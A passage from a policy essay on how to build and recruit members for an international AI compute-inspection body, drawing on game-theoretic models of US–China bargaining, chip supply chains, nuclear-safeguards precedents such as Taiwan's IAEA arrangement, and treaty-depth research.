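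Export controls can also weaken the incentive to comply if governments use them too freely, because a state that expects to lose access to chips whatever it does has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* argues that broad restrictions on companies without clear military ties may push activity into other jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models end up.

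The body could adopt a clause like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that follow its rules. A state that accepted inspection and reported its chips could then buy more of them without joining. The body would have fewer formal members but no less coverage, and its rules would look less like a demand for allegiance. The clause would be especially useful for Taiwan, which is not a UN member and might not be able to join a UN treaty.

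### What joining costs a state with no frontier AI

The fees would be trivial for most states. The UN's scale of contributions has a minimum share of 0.001%. If an AI body used that scale and had a budget of $500 million a year, its poorest members would each pay $5,000 annually.

A state's paperwork would depend on where the treaty set its limits. The Trager scheme suggests licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A state with neither would need a law, an official to answer letters and a short declaration. The 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give many more states something to monitor. That draft also includes research controls, so even a government with no large data centre might have to tell its scientists what not to work on.

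Joining would also mean giving up some freedom to build frontier AI later without supervision. That freedom is worth little to a country that could never afford to use it, but much more to India, or to a Gulf state with cheap energy and money to invest. This is one reason to let such states help set the limits and to write down how the limits can change.

The rules on trade with outsiders could be the largest burden of membership. If members had to refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and China or the United States was one of them, a small state would have to give up a major supplier to join. The states that signed both the September Call and the Shanghai agreement have so far avoided that choice. The ozone treaty gave developing countries easier initial limits, and an AI agreement could similarly let small members keep buying from outsiders for several years. This would weaken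 the threat against those outsiders while the exemption lasted.

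## Would the United States and China join, and what if they did not?

Small states would not have to choose between suppliers if the United States and China both joined. Neither is close to admitting inspectors, since the United States opposes any new global governance structure and China's own AI organisation does not carry out inspections. Either government could change its position, probably depending on what it expects to gain from racing the other.

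### Why two states outweigh all the others

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American companies also design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder.

China is far behind the United States in AI hardware and revenue. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

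China matters because its models are close to the best, about seven months behind American ones according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. No third country is close. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would need a couple of years to reach the frontier. A body without China could inspect 90% of the world's AI compute and still miss the only country likely to overtake the United States soon.

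### The entry decision as a two-player game

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden uses. In an appendix they ask whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement based on such chips. Each power can cooperate or secretly race, and if one finds the other cheating, it races too. The answer depends on four quantities:

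- The value of a deal is set at 1. The present balance of power continues and the two powers avoid the worst risks together.
- The value of winning is what a decisive lead in AI would be worth without a catastrophe. A value of 1.5 means that winning is half as good again as the deal.
- The chance of catastrophe is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in disaster for both, through war, misuse or loss of control over AI. Disaster is worth 0.
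- The chance of winning is the probability that the power that breaks the deal first goes on to win the race. Losing is also worth 0.

A power does better by cooperating when

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. With those figures, cheating is worthwhile only for a power with more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. They expect quick detection to keep a cheater's chance of winning nearer 50%, because the other side would respond before the cheater had built much of a lead.

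The paper treats joining as the same game, except that one power starts ahead and so has better odds. According to the paper, joining may still be worthwhile for a leader with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values, but at the values it suggests, racing is slightly better. Multiplying the value of winning (1.5) by the chances of avoiding catastrophe (0.9) and of winning (0.8) makes racing worth 1.08 to that leader, compared with 1 for the deal. The leader would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or the value of winning below about 1.39.

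The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which joining pays.

| Leader's chance of winning | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Joining always pays | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% | 65% |

If the danger is high enough, racing is not worthwhile even for a power certain to win. Aarne and Petrie's formula for this threshold contains a mistake. The correct formula is 1 − 1 ÷ (value of winning), which gives 33% in their example, while the printed version gives 67%.

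On these numbers, the United States is harder to recruit than China. With a seven-month lead and most of the world's compute, American officials could easily put their chance of winning at 80% or more. China's chance would then be 20% at best, which makes racing worth only 0.27 to it. China would gain 0.73 from the deal and could give some of that away and still benefit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could win over a reluctant leader with concessions, and a concession worth 0.08 would be enough here. The obvious concession is to freeze the American lead, though a Chinese government might find that harder to accept than the arithmetic implies.

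Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result for the 80% leader. Aarne and Petrie treat losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3, racing rises to 1.13. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the harm from catastrophe exceed anything a state could win. If catastrophe counts as −1 in Aarne and Petrie's model, racing falls to 0.98 and the leader should join. Nobody can measure these values precisely enough to know whether racing would be above or below 1 for a real government.

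The 10% figure has a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. But governments make the decision, and a president who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% will value racing at 1.19.

### What the game leaves out

The model treats each power as a single decision-maker, which leaves out internal opposition. An American president who wanted a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and AI companies would lobby against limits on their main business. Chinese leaders don't face that vote, but they would have to overrule officials whose job is to keep foreigners out of sensitive sites.

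Secrecy can also discourage rivals from signing. Each knows its own secret projects but not the other's, so both might think they have an 80% chance of winning, even though their real chances can't add up to more than 100%. Both may then prefer to race.

The model also omits any harm that inspection does to an honest member. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors but also help an enemy choose targets. If a government feared that inspectors were spies, it would value the deal at less than 1 even if nobody cheated.

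A pause may also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a verified pause during which both countries keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from learning what the leader has done. As the follower adds chips, it could catch up faster by secretly restarting, and by month 24 it would need less than six months. This leaves the other side less time to respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

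These figures are illustrative, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Stanford HAI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 implies a doubling about every seven months, so compute may grow a little more slowly than Gan assumes. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months from signature to entry into force. For a pause between two powers to hold while everyone else ratifies, monitoring may need to be much cheaper than it is now.

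### Would the rest follow?

Who joins an inspectorate depends on more than two countries, even if two may be enough to describe who reaches the frontier first. Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. They assume that both governments become alarmed enough about superintelligence to stop developing it, and concede that neither was that alarmed in mid-2025. Much of the coalition's appeal to other states would come from that alarm, so a milder bargain, such as the two governments' arrangement on AI incidents, would not have the same effect.

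They then expect other governments to sign as they come to understand the danger. This is plausible up to a point, because if two rivals gave up a race that each hoped to win, other governments would have good reason to think the danger was real. But those governments might also suspect the two leaders of trying to stop anyone else from catching up. India and Nigeria have heard the warnings about frontier AI and still put development first.

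Reluctant states would get inducements first and then, if necessary, sanctions. Joint pressure from Washington and Moscow worked on many states in the nuclear case, but not on India, Israel or Pakistan, which believed their security depended on staying out. An AI coalition would probably get a similar result, with most states joining and a few capable ones staying out. The United States and China would also have to punish their own friends, which the United States never did to Israel over its nuclear weapons.

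If some states still refused, the coalition would deny them chips and manufacturing equipment and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. This might work, but it would not make them members. It supports only the narrower claim that two determined powers could prevent most other countries from building frontier AI, whether or not those countries joined.

The draft treaty's governance could also put states off. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly. By joining, the other 191 UN members would accept limits that those two governments could change without them. To get most states to sign, an AI body would probably have to reserve seats for every region, as the nuclear agency's Board does.

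### If one or both stayed out

If the United States joined and China didn't, the effect would depend on what the body did. Inspections that only checked safety procedures would slow American companies slightly, and Washington might tolerate that. A halt to frontier training would be much harder to sustain. Scher and colleagues think a lone American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while Gan estimates 12 months because China would have less to copy.

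Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium on superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races. They find that a leader that greatly fears catastrophe, and expects to win even at a slower pace, may still pause while a less fearful follower races to overtake it, an outcome they call "Subversion". In their other scenarios, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they could trust each other.

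None of those situations has the follower pausing while the leader races, but current statements come closest to that combination. If China joined without the United States, inspectors could reach at most 28% of the world's AI compute and none of the leading American sites. China might accept a body with light duties, since it would gain influence over the rules and some credit for joining, but it would have little reason to accept limits on training that its main rival ignored.

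If the United States and China both stayed out, a body of 191 states would cover about 18% of AI compute and almost no frontier training. The nearest precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, which has more than 70 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. An AI inspection body could do slightly better, because American and Chinese companies use data centres in other countries, whose governments could let inspectors in. It could also train inspectors and test their methods before the two powers were ready to join.

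Both powers might also join if military systems were exempt. The nuclear powers got a similar exemption. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA, but inspecting all of them would have doubled its safeguards budget, so Australia and other industrial states proposed full inspections only at advanced or commercially sensitive plants. This approach reassured commercial competitors, but nobody expected it to limit American or British weapons.

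For AI, a military exemption could defeat the purpose of the treaty, because a general-purpose model is no less dangerous if an army trains it. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training runs to 10^24 operations, which a thousand H100 chips running at half speed would complete in about 23 days. If the limit were 10^26, the same chips would need more than six years to reach it. An exemption would be tolerable only if the treaty capped the number of chips at military sites and let inspectors count them as they arrived, even if inspectors never saw what the chips were doing.

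### Chipmakers and data-centre hosts

A few smaller economies have more influence over AI than the models they build would give them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three scarce inputs: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC in Taiwan makes the wafers and does the packaging for the leading chip designers. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials.

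Huawei's difficulties show how much these suppliers matter. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan all took part in a chip registry, inspectors could track nearly every powerful chip made outside China from the factory onward.

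That exception is still too large to ignore. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which at half speed could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three days. Suppliers can keep China well behind in total compute, but they can't replace inspectors there.

Of the four economies, only the Netherlands has signed the September Call, and Taiwan would face objections from Beijing if it tried.

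Each country that hosts data centres has less power on its own, because a developer it turns away can go to another, so a body would need most of them to join. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reports that Malaysia had been on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and names India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the states whose AI plans depended on more compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with France holding 37%. A list of indispensable hosts drawn up today would soon be out of date, much sooner than a list of chipmakers.

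### How nuclear inspectors reach Taiwan

Taiwan cannot join most UN bodies, but nuclear inspectors have worked there for decades. The United States first inspected the island's nuclear facilities itself under a 1955 agreement, then handed the job to the IAEA through a three-way agreement in 1964, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*. The three parties signed a replacement on 6 December 1971, three days before the agency's Board recognised Beijing as China's representative. Its terms are in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972):

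1. Taiwan and the United States jointly report any nuclear material, equipment or facility that the United States transfers to the island. Within 30 days, the agency either adds the item to an inventory or explains why it can't apply safeguards.
2. Taiwan promises not to use anything on the inventory for a military purpose, and the agency inspects it. Plutonium or other special material produced with a listed item goes on the inventory too.
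3. The United States suspends its own right to inspect the listed items.
4. If the agency can no longer do its job, the items come off the inventory and the American right revives.

Taiwan agreed to treat everything nuclear on the island as if the United States had supplied it, as the White House explained to Congress in January 2014. Its agreement with the United States therefore covers material from other countries, which an agreement about American supplies would normally exclude. Other suppliers, including Canada and France, have sent material on the same basis. When the United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, an American law kept the agreement in force, and two nominally unofficial offices now handle nuclear cooperation between the two sides. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the measures of the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, becoming the first place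 with a significant nuclear programme to do so.

The arrangement survived strong opposition from Beijing. In April 1972, a Romanian diplomat reported that the agency's staff, under American pressure, were preparing an inspection that they were willing to carry out "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing informed (Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*). By October they had scheduled one, arguing that neither the Board nor the General Conference had cancelled the earlier agreements (Romanian Embassy in Vienna, *Telegram 078708*, 1972). In November, China told Canada that it rejected any further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections, according to a telegram by Aninoiu (1972). The agency's staff doubted that ending the inspections would persuade China to join. China joined in 1984 even though the arrangement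 was still in place.

Parts of this would work well for AI. American companies design most of the advanced chips that TSMC makes, so Taiwan could agree to treat every such chip on the island as American for inspection purposes. The two unofficial offices could sign with the AI body and add new duties later by letter.

But the United States would have to take part in any similar arrangement for inspecting Taiwan, and the timing would be worse than it was for the IAEA. In 1972 China was outside the IAEA, and the agency could rely on existing agreements. A new AI body would have none, and China might be a founder. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that Beijing represents the whole of China, including Taiwan, in international relations. China would have to tolerate inspections it had not authorised, as it has tolerated nuclear inspections in Taiwan since 1984. It might do so if the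 alternative were no inspection of TSMC at all, since it has as much interest as anyone in knowing where the chips go. This is not guaranteed, however. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has no similar arrangement with the convention's inspectors.

### Could small holdouts become havens?

The number of countries that could serve as compute havens depends on the size of the training run. The table assumes a 90-day run on H100 chips operating at half speed. It also assumes that each chip costs about $31,000, the 2025 price, and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including power for servers and cooling.

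| Training run (operations) | Chips | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 260 | $8 million | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | $80 million | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 26,000 | $800 million | 36 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 260,000 | $8 billion | 360 megawatts |

Almost any state could host the smallest of these runs. The largest would need as much electricity as a city and more chips than a smuggler could easily hide. Few small countries could host one that large without a foreign company's money and the suppliers' consent.

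Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over six. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

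Havens would therefore be a greater threat to a freeze than to supervised development. If members kept advancing under inspection, a haven would usually be some years behind them. If they stopped, developers in the haven could eventually catch up using equipment that many countries could afford. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips for this reason, but those restrictions would not bind a state outside the treaty either.

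Developers already move work across borders to avoid controls. *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that in 2025 Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest chip smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

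Inspectors may not get much warning of a new data centre. According to Finke, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Inspectors would have to detect orders for chips and power equipment, because a training run could be weeks away by the time the building appeared in satellite images.

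The Malaysian case also suggests a remedy. The engineers came from China, the chips came from an American company, and Malaysia provided the building and electricity. If the United States and China were both members and applied the rules to their companies abroad, a small country that refused to join would lose most of the developers who might want to work there. If either power stayed out, its companies could train models in any country that allowed it, and persuading small states to join one by one would mostly shift the training to other countries.

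## Must a body that everyone joins be weak?

To stop developers from moving abroad, an AI body would need both great powers and most of the countries that could host data centres. The evidence is mixed on whether a membership that wide would weaken the rules. Many political scientists would expect it to, because an agreement that nearly 200 governments can accept may require little more than the least willing of them would do anyway, but much depends on whether every member has to accept the same duties.

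### What good compliance can hide

In the early 1990s several scholars found that states nearly always keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They imagined a school-board member who cuts her orchestras' rehearsals, then counts the wrong notes at their concerts and at those of a district that kept its rehearsals. She finds no difference and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

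A good compliance record therefore means little without a measure of depth. Downs and colleagues found that many American arms agreements since 1945 had very little depth. The first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

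They also calculated how much punishment a deeper treaty needs. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. A 5% reduction holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of renewed high tariffs, enough to wipe out its gain. Larger reductions need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if the punishment never ended, the largest reduction that would hold is about 37%.

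An AI body would have a similar problem. Governments without data centres would have little reason to lie about them on a yearly form. A halt to frontier training would be harder to enforce, because a leading developer could gain a great deal by cheating, and other members would have to be willing to impose a severe penalty. In a body of 190 states, some would trade heavily with the cheat and so prefer not to punish it.

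### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom turned this into advice about membership. Many organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want, and the three thought this sensible because a small group of committed states can agree on strict rules and admit others as they become willing to accept them.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the reasoning with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water, numbered from cleanest to dirtiest. Members vote on a single limit, and the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, the limit is the one state six prefers. If only the five cleanest join, it is the much stricter one that state three prefers.

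Suppose the states would each emit between 1 and 11 units without a limit, and that the limit is a maximum, so states already below it needn't change anything.

| Treaty | Limit | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 |
| The five cleanest states | 3 | 63 |
| All eleven states, with a limit they accept now | 6 | 51 |
| All eleven states, after the rest come round to the strict limit | 3 | 30 |

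The small group has the stricter rule, but it removes only 3 units of pollution because just two of its members have to cut any. The loose treaty with all eleven states removes 15 units.

The case for starting small therefore depends on the last row of the table. Starting small is a good strategy if the dirtier states eventually accept the strict limit, and a poor one otherwise.

For AI, the most willing states and the states with the most to inspect are different countries. The twenty governments that signed the September Call could probably agree on strict rules fairly quickly, but they host at most 18% of the world's AI compute.

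### When members can have different limits

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from setting a single limit for every state. If each state can have its own limit, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's. For example, two states that care about clean water gain nothing by polluting more to please a third, because the third wants permission only for its own pollution.

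He tests this with a bargaining model. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the others accept it or wait for a new proposal. In his example, without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit and a fifth would emit 2.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
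| Each of the three similar states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

In this case, widening the treaty to include the fifth state also deepens it. Three of the other states make larger cuts than they would if the fifth state stayed out, because it cuts by a third in return.

Gilligan acknowledges a large gap in the model. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. It joins only because, in the model, no treaty starts until every invited state accepts. Real treaties rarely work that way, so although the result shows that a wide treaty *can* be deep, getting the reluctant state to sign still takes inducements such as chips or market access.

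The Montreal Protocol fits the argument well. It took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow, citing research that found it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That may be true of the first version, which only required industrial countries to halve consumption. But in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC consumption, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, while dozens more states were joining. Developing countries had a later timetable, so their joining did not slow the others down.

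Some policies do have to be identical for every member. Countries that share a currency share one money supply, and the European Union required members to meet strict conditions on inflation and deficits before adopting the euro. A limit on AI training is probably more like a shared currency than like the ozone timetable, because developers would go to any member that could permit training runs ten times larger than the rest. But the amount of inspection can vary a great deal between a country with no data centres and one with thousands.

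### What the treaty record shows

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all countries. They recorded whether each one had certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They controlled for each treaty's age, its subject and whether it dealt with a global problem.

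| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Enforcement | 6% more, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

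Numerical targets made states less likely to ratify, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance for developing countries more than offset the effect of the targets. On these estimates, a treaty with both targets and assistance would attract about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2).

The 648% figure probably overstates the effect of assistance, because part of the difference may come from which countries the drafters wanted to join. Drafters who want the whole world to sign usually offer aid to poorer countries, but the sample also includes agreements such as a European convention on transporting animals, which few states elsewhere had reason to join.

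The finding on monitoring also needs caution, because Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty provided for monitoring, and they concede that many of these provisions may be nominal. A government willing to submit reports may object to inspectors in a data centre. Many states that accepted basic nuclear inspections have still not added the protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

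A body can also weaken after it opens. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1948, or to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Each organisation increased trade most when it had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as others joined until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

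Bearce and colleagues blame consensus, which in practice gave every member a veto. A country that lost a trade dispute under the GATT could block the ruling against it. Each new member could also hold up a new agreement. The trade talks that opened in Doha in 2001 had effectively ended by 2015 without a general agreement. Lax admission is an unlikely explanation, since later applicants generally faced stricter terms. But the earliest members had already cut the very high tariffs left over from the war, so later rounds may have had less to remove.

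The trade case suggests that voting rules matter at least as much as the number of members. An AI body that let any of 190 governments block a change to its technical limits would soon enforce obsolete limits. Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation that compute thresholds be open to revision as often as every couple of months.

### Three tiers for AI

Tiered obligations apply Gilligan's point. All members accept the same limits on AI development, but the evidence each must provide depends on what it has. The table sketches one version, in which the frontier tier starts at about 260,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days at half their peak speed.

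| Tier | Which states | What the state does | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large data centres | Fewer than 1,000 advanced chips in the country | Files a yearly declaration and gives notice of any large site at the planning stage | Compare the declaration with chip sales and satellite images, and visit if they conflict |
| Host | More than 1,000 chips, but no frontier site or developer | Registers its chips, reports transfers and makes operators keep usage records | Check chip locations remotely, visit sites and examine the records |
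| Frontier | A site or linked sites with 260,000 chips, or a company that trains frontier models | Gives notice of large training runs and supplies continuous usage data | Monitor the largest sites all year, remotely and in person |

If a country has 400 advanced chips, all in universities, it sends in a short form each year after ratifying the treaty. If a foreign company later plans a data centre there with 20,000 chips, the government has to report the plan before construction starts, and the country moves into the host tier when the chips arrive. The country needs no new treaty, because it accepted the duties of all three tiers when it joined. The nuclear agency's Small Quantities Protocol works much as this would, though its original version didn't require the initial declaration.

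Usage records matter in the host tier because a visit shows only what the chips are doing that day. A host with 200,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, between one visit and the next. For frontier sites, Belfield describes a check that could run continuously, in which the inspector sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The inspector learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

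Limits should apply to a country's total and to linked sites, not to single buildings. Otherwise a developer could split its chips among many small data centres and keep the country in the lowest tier.

The design has two weaknesses. It makes joining easy for the states that were never the main difficulty, and it would put most of the burden on the United States and China. The nuclear system instead gave the strongest states the lightest duties, which helped get them to join.

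A strict limit on training would also shrink the lowest tier. A country with 1,000 chips would need years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but only weeks to complete one of 10^24, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites would take many countries out of the lowest tier, and stricter obligations would then start to reduce membership again.

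### Everyone at once, or a few first?

Governments could build the body in three ways. They could negotiate with every state through the United Nations from the start, begin with a small group and widen it, or let two rival bodies grow and merge them later.

A UN negotiation would let every state help write the rules, so none would have to accept a text written without it. But the talks might never finish. The chemical weapons treaty took thirteen years to negotiate, and the Doha trade talks went on for fourteen without success. Negotiators could save time by settling the structure in the treaty and leaving the numbers to a board that can vote. They would still need a way to proceed if a government refused to agree to anything.

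Belfield's plan begins with a few states and has five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and staff and agree on how to run the tests.
3. Governments turn this practice into common safeguards at a series of AI summits.
4. A new agency checks compliance, first from published documents and then by remote monitoring.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections at the largest data centres.

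He expected the first members to be American allies, without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. He took encouragement from the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The plan dates from September 2024 and relies on American leadership. Government institutes now test frontier models, but the US government rejects the kind of agency that the plan's later phases would create. If its allies went ahead without it, they could develop methods and train inspectors, but they would have very few frontier sites to practise at.

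Scher and colleagues also start small, but with the United States and China, and let other states join over time. Their draft comes with a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. The plan's order of inspection is nearly the reverse of Belfield's. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips at first, then need fewer visits once engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. The difference makes sense, because rivals who suspect each other of cheating can't begin by reading one another's documents, as allies can.

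Both plans risk producing rules that latecomers refuse. In Gilligan's example, the state that writes the treaty keeps 51% of its pollution while otherwise identical states keep 11%. Founders of an AI body would also be tempted to favor themselves, perhaps by setting the training limit just above their own latest models. China would be suspicious of rules that American allies had written without it, and India might be just as suspicious of rules written by the United States and China. The founders could reduce the risk by leaving some provisions open until later members join, though they would be less sure of what they had agreed to.

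The third order may come about without anyone choosing it. China already has an organisation in Shanghai, and the September Call could lead to another body. Argentina and Brazil are a partial precedent. Both had run secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. They then signed an agreement with the IAEA under which its inspectors work alongside the joint agency's, and both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

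Argentina and Brazil could do this partly because nuclear inspectors everywhere count the same materials in the same units. AI has no such common measure yet. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a compute threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also the computation used to improve and run it afterwards. Two bodies could therefore adopt the same limit of 10^25 operations but count different computation toward it. Agreeing on definitions now would demand little of either side and make a later merger much easier. There would also be little to merge until the Shanghai organisation acquired inspectors.

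### The clause that decides when a treaty starts

Even after its text is finished, a treaty can take decades to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. More than 170 states have ratified it, far more than the 65 that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed to enter into force. The test-ban treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s.

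Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The negotiators included the list because several nuclear powers did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel did so too. India objected strongly to a clause that made the treaty depend on its consent, and blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Supporters instead took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Under the adopted text, any of the 44 listed states could still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

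The treaty is not yet in force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An AI body in the same position could study satellite images and sales records, but it would have no right to enter a data centre.

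Other treaties have used easier rules. The table shows who could delay an AI treaty under each rule, based on the United States' 72% share of AI compute.

| Entry-into-force rule | Example | Who could block an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A few ratifications | The Shanghai organisation: 3 | Nobody |
| A larger number, from any states | Chemical Weapons Convention: 65 | Only a very large group |
| A few named states and a number of others | Non-Proliferation Treaty: 3 named and 40 others | Each named state |
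| A share of the activity | Montreal Protocol: 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of CFC consumption | The United States, if the share is above 28% |
| A long list of named states | Nuclear test ban: 44 | Each of the 44 |

A rule based on a share of compute would measure coverage directly, but almost any version would give the United States a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar problem. It needed ratification by states responsible for 55% of industrial countries' emissions, so once the United States had pulled out, it could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004.

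An AI treaty could avoid much of this by taking effect in two stages. The organisation would open after perhaps 50 or 60 ratifications from any states. It could then collect declarations, help governments write their laws and train inspectors. Continuous monitoring and limits on AI training would begin only when both the United States and China had ratified, so neither would have to restrain itself while the other did not. However, the body might spend years, or decades, with only its light duties in force.

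The drafters could also let states waive the conditions for themselves. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take effect only after ratifications by every state in the region and several outside powers. But any state that ratified could waive those conditions for itself, and most did. By 1969 the treaty was in force among those states, while Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Cuba were still outside it. Cuba was the last to join, in 2002, and the treaty has covered all 33 states in the region since then.

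## Does wide membership make the body more legitimate?

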